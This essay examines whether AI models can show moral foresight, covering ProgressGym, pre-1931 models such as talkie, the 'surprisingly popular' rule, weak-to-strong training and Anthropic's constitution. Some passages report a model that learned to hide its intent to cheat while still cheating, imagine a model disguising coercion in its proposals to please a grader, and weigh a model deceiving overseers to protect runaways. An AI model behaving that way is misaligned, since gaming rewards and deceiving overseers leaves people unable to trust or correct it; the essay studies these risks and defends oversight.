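Raters judge answers rather than the moral positions described in them. Someone who opposes a ban on animal farming may still prefer an answer that accurately states the case for the ban. Ratings can teach a model to describe unpopular views well, but they don't show which of those views are right.

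### Training toward later opinion

One alternative is to train a model on where opinion is going. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this, *ProgressGym*, from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for the people of the past. They asked the models thousands of moral questions and summarised each model's answers as 19 numbers to measure how close any two models' values were.

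The PG-Predict test gives a training method the preferences of one century after another, with the goal of producing a model close to the values of later centuries. For each century, the test takes the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and the score is the sum of these values. If there were only three centuries, a model with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, from earliest to latest, would score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1. A model with the same similarities in reverse order would score 0.9 three times, or 2.7, because it is closest to the last century. The maximum score on the full test is 45.

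The simplest method just follows each century's preferences. The others extrapolate, drawing a straight line through the last two centuries' answers or a curve through the last three. If people rejected an answer in one century (−1) and accepted it in the next (+1), the straight line predicts +3, which the method treats as a strong preference. Qiu and colleagues combined each approach with two ways of training on preferences, one that uses a reward model (RLHF) and one that does without (DPO). The better of two variants scored as follows:

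| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Following current preferences | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Straight-line extrapolation | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Curved extrapolation | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF and slightly hurt with DPO, but the best score came from following without extrapolating. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

The models are also weak stand-ins for people of the past. Llama 3 was trained on a vast amount of modern text before it was trained on texts from a given century, and another modern model had cleaned those older texts and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model answered that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a recent textbook than a medieval king's subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models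 have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

The main problem, which better models would not fix, is that the score rewards closeness to later values, whatever those values are. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction counts as progress. That avoids building in their own opinions, but it means that later values count as better.

Eugenics shows what could go wrong. Suppose that the share of educated people who favoured sterilisation laws was 10 percent in 1890, 20 percent in 1900 and 35 percent in 1910. These figures are invented, but support did grow in those years. Extrapolating from 1910 gives:

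| Year | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 50% | 55% |
| 1930 | 65% | 80% |

In 1910, a model trained on current opinion would have leaned against sterilisation, which 65 percent opposed, while a model trained on the forecast for 1930 would have recommended it. A developer who checked that forecast in 1930 might well have found it accurate and trusted the method more. PG-Predict would not have revealed the mistake either, because its time steps are a century long and support for eugenics rose and collapsed in less than a century.

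Shorter steps make forecasts easier to check. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) designed a test on 16 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The test gives a model the answers up to some year, has it predict later ones, and compares its forecasts with those of simple statistical methods, such as repeating the last figure. One question is about same-sex relations, which 11 percent of Americans called "not wrong" in 1973 and 62 percent in 2021. Ghenis notes that reforms can provoke a backlash, and that support for gay rights has recently fallen on several measures after years of growth. A good forecaster would predict such reversals, but predicting a backlash doesn't show whether it is justified. The same limit applies to forecasts based on argument advantage.

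### Models that have not read the ending

A *historically bounded model* is a language model trained only on text written before a fixed date. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests using such models to test methods of forecasting and invention. For example, researchers could ask a model with a 1989 cutoff to reinvent the web. Researchers could similarly ask a model with a 1910 cutoff to judge eugenics without information about what happened next.

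Such models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one trained on text from 1700 to 1913, and mentions another family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

It is difficult to keep later text out of a historical model's training data. talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany because some later text got past the filters. Levine and colleagues also used two modern Claude models to teach it to hold a conversation, one to judge its answers and the other to chat with it. They accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built their model's practice answers only from words in the old passages. Their model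 could still describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to their largest source, which dated some journals by the year the series began. They warn that leaked social values, which matter most for a test of moral foresight, would be harder to detect than leaked events.

Hindsight gets in through the preservation of texts as well as through leaks. Evans speaks of a "shadow of the future" on old texts, because what people preserve depends on what they later care about. Libraries have more reason to keep and scan Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* than the pamphlets of a forgotten crank. Douglass may therefore be more prominent in the surviving texts a model is trained on than he was to a reader in 1850.

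The surviving texts also leave people out. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) criticises talkie partly on this ground. According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), the paper objects that white, male, elite voices dominate the model's training text, and that its bigoted answers reach the public as historical truth. The paper calls for historians and archivists to help design such models. These omissions are a serious problem for judging sterilisation laws, because the inmates of institutions published almost nothing.

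### Ten disagreements out of twelve

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) compared the moral views of talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Each model completed 12 sentences about subjects such as contraception, spanking and married women's paid work, and their completions took opposite sides on 10 of them. For example, talkie's completions called it justifiable to strike a misbehaving child and predicted that marriages between people of different races would fail because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

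To learn how talking to such a model affects people today, the researchers had 240 adults in Britain and the United States talk to one of the two models and predict its answers. Those who used talkie became less inclined to think that people a century ago valued kindness and honesty more than people do now.

The 10 disagreements are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The researchers chose contested subjects, including some from survey questions on which American opinion had changed a lot, so they could expect a model from 1930 and one from 2026 to differ. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so they had to force it to choose. talkie's answers matched the oldest available polls on only five of the eight questions from early Gallup surveys, and those polls date from after its cutoff.

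The study suggests that a model trained on the writing of one period will often repeat that period's opinions when simply asked for its views. The study can't serve as a test of foresight, because neither model's answers establish what is right. The 12 subjects include capital punishment and abortion, on which people still disagree.

### A fair test of moral foresight

A fair test would measure whether a model can identify which unpopular proposals of its own time people now judge right. As in the test suggested for the markers, researchers could start from every reform bill in one legislature, this time in the 1920s, and keep the 200 that had little support. They would remove the sponsors' names and have a model with a cutoff of 1930 choose the 20 most likely to be right. They would separately have it predict which proposals would become popular, since a model might be good at one task and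 bad at the other.

Judges from several moral traditions would then rate the same proposals without seeing the model's choices. Suppose they agreed that 20 of the 200 were right. A model that chose at random would find two of those 20 on average. It would find at least five about 3 percent of the time and at least six less than 1 percent of the time, so finding six would be real evidence of foresight.

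The model would also have to beat simpler methods, such as choosing every bill that gives someone a new right or rejecting every bill that uses force on its supposed beneficiaries. The researchers would need to test for leaked values too. One way is to test the model as it was before its training in conversation, which used modern models. The researchers would give it a description of a bill and compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations, "the state later apologised for this law" and "other states soon copied this law". Levine and colleagues already use this method with historical events.

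Some of the tools are ready. The official release, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes a modern model with the same design and the same amount of training computation. If the modern model also failed to pick out the right proposals, talkie's failure would be due to a lack of ability, not its early cutoff. That is a real possibility, since these models are still weak. When Luo and colleagues asked talkie about well-known events from before its cutoff, it gave the right year and a correct account for only about a third of them. Their own model did so for 6 percent.

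Nobody seems to have run such a test. Levine and colleagues have published early results on how surprising later events are to talkie, but Active History, the site that carried the historians' critique, objects that they did not provide enough evidence for others to reproduce their experiment. Even a good result would not solve the hindsight problem, but it would show that someone in 1930 could have reasoned from the available texts to our moral views, which nobody can show now.

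### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Another approach is to look for signs of knowledge within current opinion. In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it, and the rule selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

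Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. So "no" gets a larger share of the answers than people predicted on average, and the rule correctly picks it. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

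A developer could apply the rule to moral ratings. If 10 percent of people condemn a practice and the average guess is that 6 percent do, the rule selects condemnation, even though 90 percent disagree. Someone looking for overlooked reformers would want this result.

But any sect could produce the same figures. Suppose its members are 10 percent of the population and, because they mostly meet one another, guess that 15 percent share their view. Everyone else guesses 5 percent. The average guess is

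*0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 5% = 6%*.

The rule works for capitals because the people who know the answer learned it from maps and schoolbooks, which are usually right. The rule assumes that people are more likely to come across evidence for an answer if it is true. But people may join a sect because their parents belonged to it, and their belief would then be just as surprisingly popular if it were false.

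In moral disputes, the rule is better at finding opinions that people hide or whose popularity others underestimate. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found in survey data from 1968 that white Americans overestimated how many other whites favoured segregation, so opposition to segregation was surprisingly popular. A prejudice that people were ashamed to admit could be surprisingly popular too. The rule may also miss reformers at the start of a campaign, since people often overestimate the size of very small groups. If 1 percent condemn a practice and the average guess is 3 percent, the rule selects the majority view.

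### Rewarding the markers

Developers could also build the historical markers into the reward. Ten cases are far too few to train a classifier on, so developers would have to write the markers as rules by hand, for example by subtracting points when a model recommends forcing a reform on beneficiaries who reject it.

The reward would depend on what the model writes, and a model can learn to write whatever scores well. It could describe a sterilisation programme as voluntary and leave out that inmates had to agree to be sterilised before they could go home. A grader that read only the text of Sweden's 1941 law, which was based on consent, would have accepted that description.

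Among the historical cases, the absence of the force marker multiplied the odds that a proposal was a correction by 2.5. If training teaches a model to make the marker seem absent from every proposal, that factor falls to 1 and the marker carries no information. Eugenicists had little reason to hide their use of force in 1907, when Indiana's legislators accepted it, but a model under training would always have a reason to hide force in its proposals.

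OpenAI researchers found something similar in 2025, when they penalised a model if its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning the intention and went on cheating.

It is safer to use the markers as questions for a model to research than as rewards. A developer can have a model look up what the affected people say about a proposal and report it with the source. Raters can then check whether the source exists and whether the model reports it accurately, without deciding whether the proposal is right. A model can still choose its sources selectively, but raters can catch that more easily than a false impression given without sources.

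### What a model might know that its raters do not

Ratings would be less of a limit if a model could learn from them what raters were trying to judge, without also learning their mistakes. Researchers study this as *weak-to-strong* training, in which a weak supervisor trains a more capable model. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. They measured success as

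*share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)*.

If a student reaches 75 percent accuracy when trained on labels from a supervisor that is right 60 percent of the time, and would reach 90 percent with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap when the training favored its own confident answers over the labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to moral rating, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

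Later methods have done better. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) that training can sometimes work without human labels. Their method searches for a set of answers in which the model can predict each one from the others, then trains the model on that set. On questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct answers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had found weak-to-strong methods that recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between two small models, compared with 23 percent for methods that human researchers had tuned. But the agents' best method did not clearly improve a production model when Anthropic tried it in training.

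A model could plausibly use knowledge its raters lack in moral questions too. A rater in 1925 might never have heard of Punnett's arithmetic or read a letter from an inmate. A model with access to both could detect that supporters of sterilisation exaggerated its benefits and would not accept the same treatment for their own children. Many errors depended on such false beliefs or double standards, and a model can check for those without a theory of morality.

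It is hard to know when weak-to-strong training has succeeded. In all these experiments, the researchers measured the student against correct answers, or at least answers they trusted more, but nobody has an agreed set of answers to a disputed moral question. The training also works best when the supervisor's mistakes look like noise to the student, whereas most raters share the moral mistakes of their period, and those mistakes run through most of the text the model was trained on. A set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, as a well-read eugenicist's opinions often were. Wen and colleagues found that their method fails when the model has no strong prior grasp of the idea in question. When they tried to make the model prefer poems that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference of their own, the method did no better than chance.

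Much therefore depends on whether models already have a concept of goodness that goes beyond human opinion. *Dialogue*, an online conversation with the AI researcher Davidad, proposes that they do. On this view, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best models grasped what it means to be good "rather than merely mirroring human values". The idea is that goodness may be a natural category that any sufficiently capable learner would discover, as it would the concept of a tree.

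Good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence that capable learners discover goodness, because a model that only mirrored its educated raters would behave much the same. The two explanations make different predictions about a model trained on older text. If capable learners do discover goodness, a very capable model trained only on text from before 1910 should object to compulsory sterilisation even where most of its sources approve. talkie's answers on race and spanking count slightly against this thesis, but talkie is far less capable than the models the thesis is about.

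### Arguing for a view and acting on it

Until someone can show that a model has moral foresight, its unpopular conclusions are about as hard to assess as a stranger's. The model can still state them, because people can answer a bad argument, and raters can judge whether an argument is accurate and clear without accepting its conclusion. But a model's arguments can do harm, since millions of people use the same model. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that an opinionated model can change its users' beliefs, and they worry that models could entrench today's moral blind spots. That is a reason for a model to give the strongest objections along with its argument.

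Acting on an unpopular moral view is riskier than holding one. The new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, and uses to train its Claude models, allows Claude to reach new and controversial conclusions when it thinks about ethics. But Claude should act conventionally by default, and treat a serious conflict with values that most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. It may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong and say why, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it, or resist being corrected or shut down. Oversight generally takes priority over Claude's ethical judgment when they conflict, because training is imperfect. A model may have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and fix this.

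The default toward shared values would have counted against early abolitionists to some extent, since a model trained this way in 1780 would have had a reason to doubt its own conclusion that the slave trade must end. But the values Anthropic has in mind are general, such as opposition to murder and exploitation, and abolitionists appealed to them. The default would do more to discourage a reformer who rejected such values altogether, as some eugenicists did when they wrote of people as breeding stock.

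Another objection is that a private company decides what Claude learns, and neither the public nor the people most affected by its decisions elect that company. Anthropic says that Claude should not obey it blindly and should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. That protects against some abuses, but it does less about an ordinary moral mistake that the company shares with most of its customers, because if Claude refuses to help with the mistake, the company can still retrain it until it agrees.

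The hardest objection is that some people who were right had to break rules. Thomas Garrett, a Quaker merchant in Delaware, hid people escaping from slavery, lost a ruinous court case over it in 1848, and carried on. Under Anthropic's rules, a model in his position could have refused to help the slave catchers but could not have lied to its overseers to protect a runaway. Anthropic accepts that its approach can prevent a model from doing the right thing in cases like this.

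Harry Sharp, who sterilised Indiana inmates before any law allowed it, was as sure as Garrett that he was doing good. A rule that lets a model defy its overseers whenever it is confident would have permitted both men to act. If a model could refuse but not deceive or sabotage, it could have declined to assist in Sharp's operations, but it could not have hidden Garrett's runaways.
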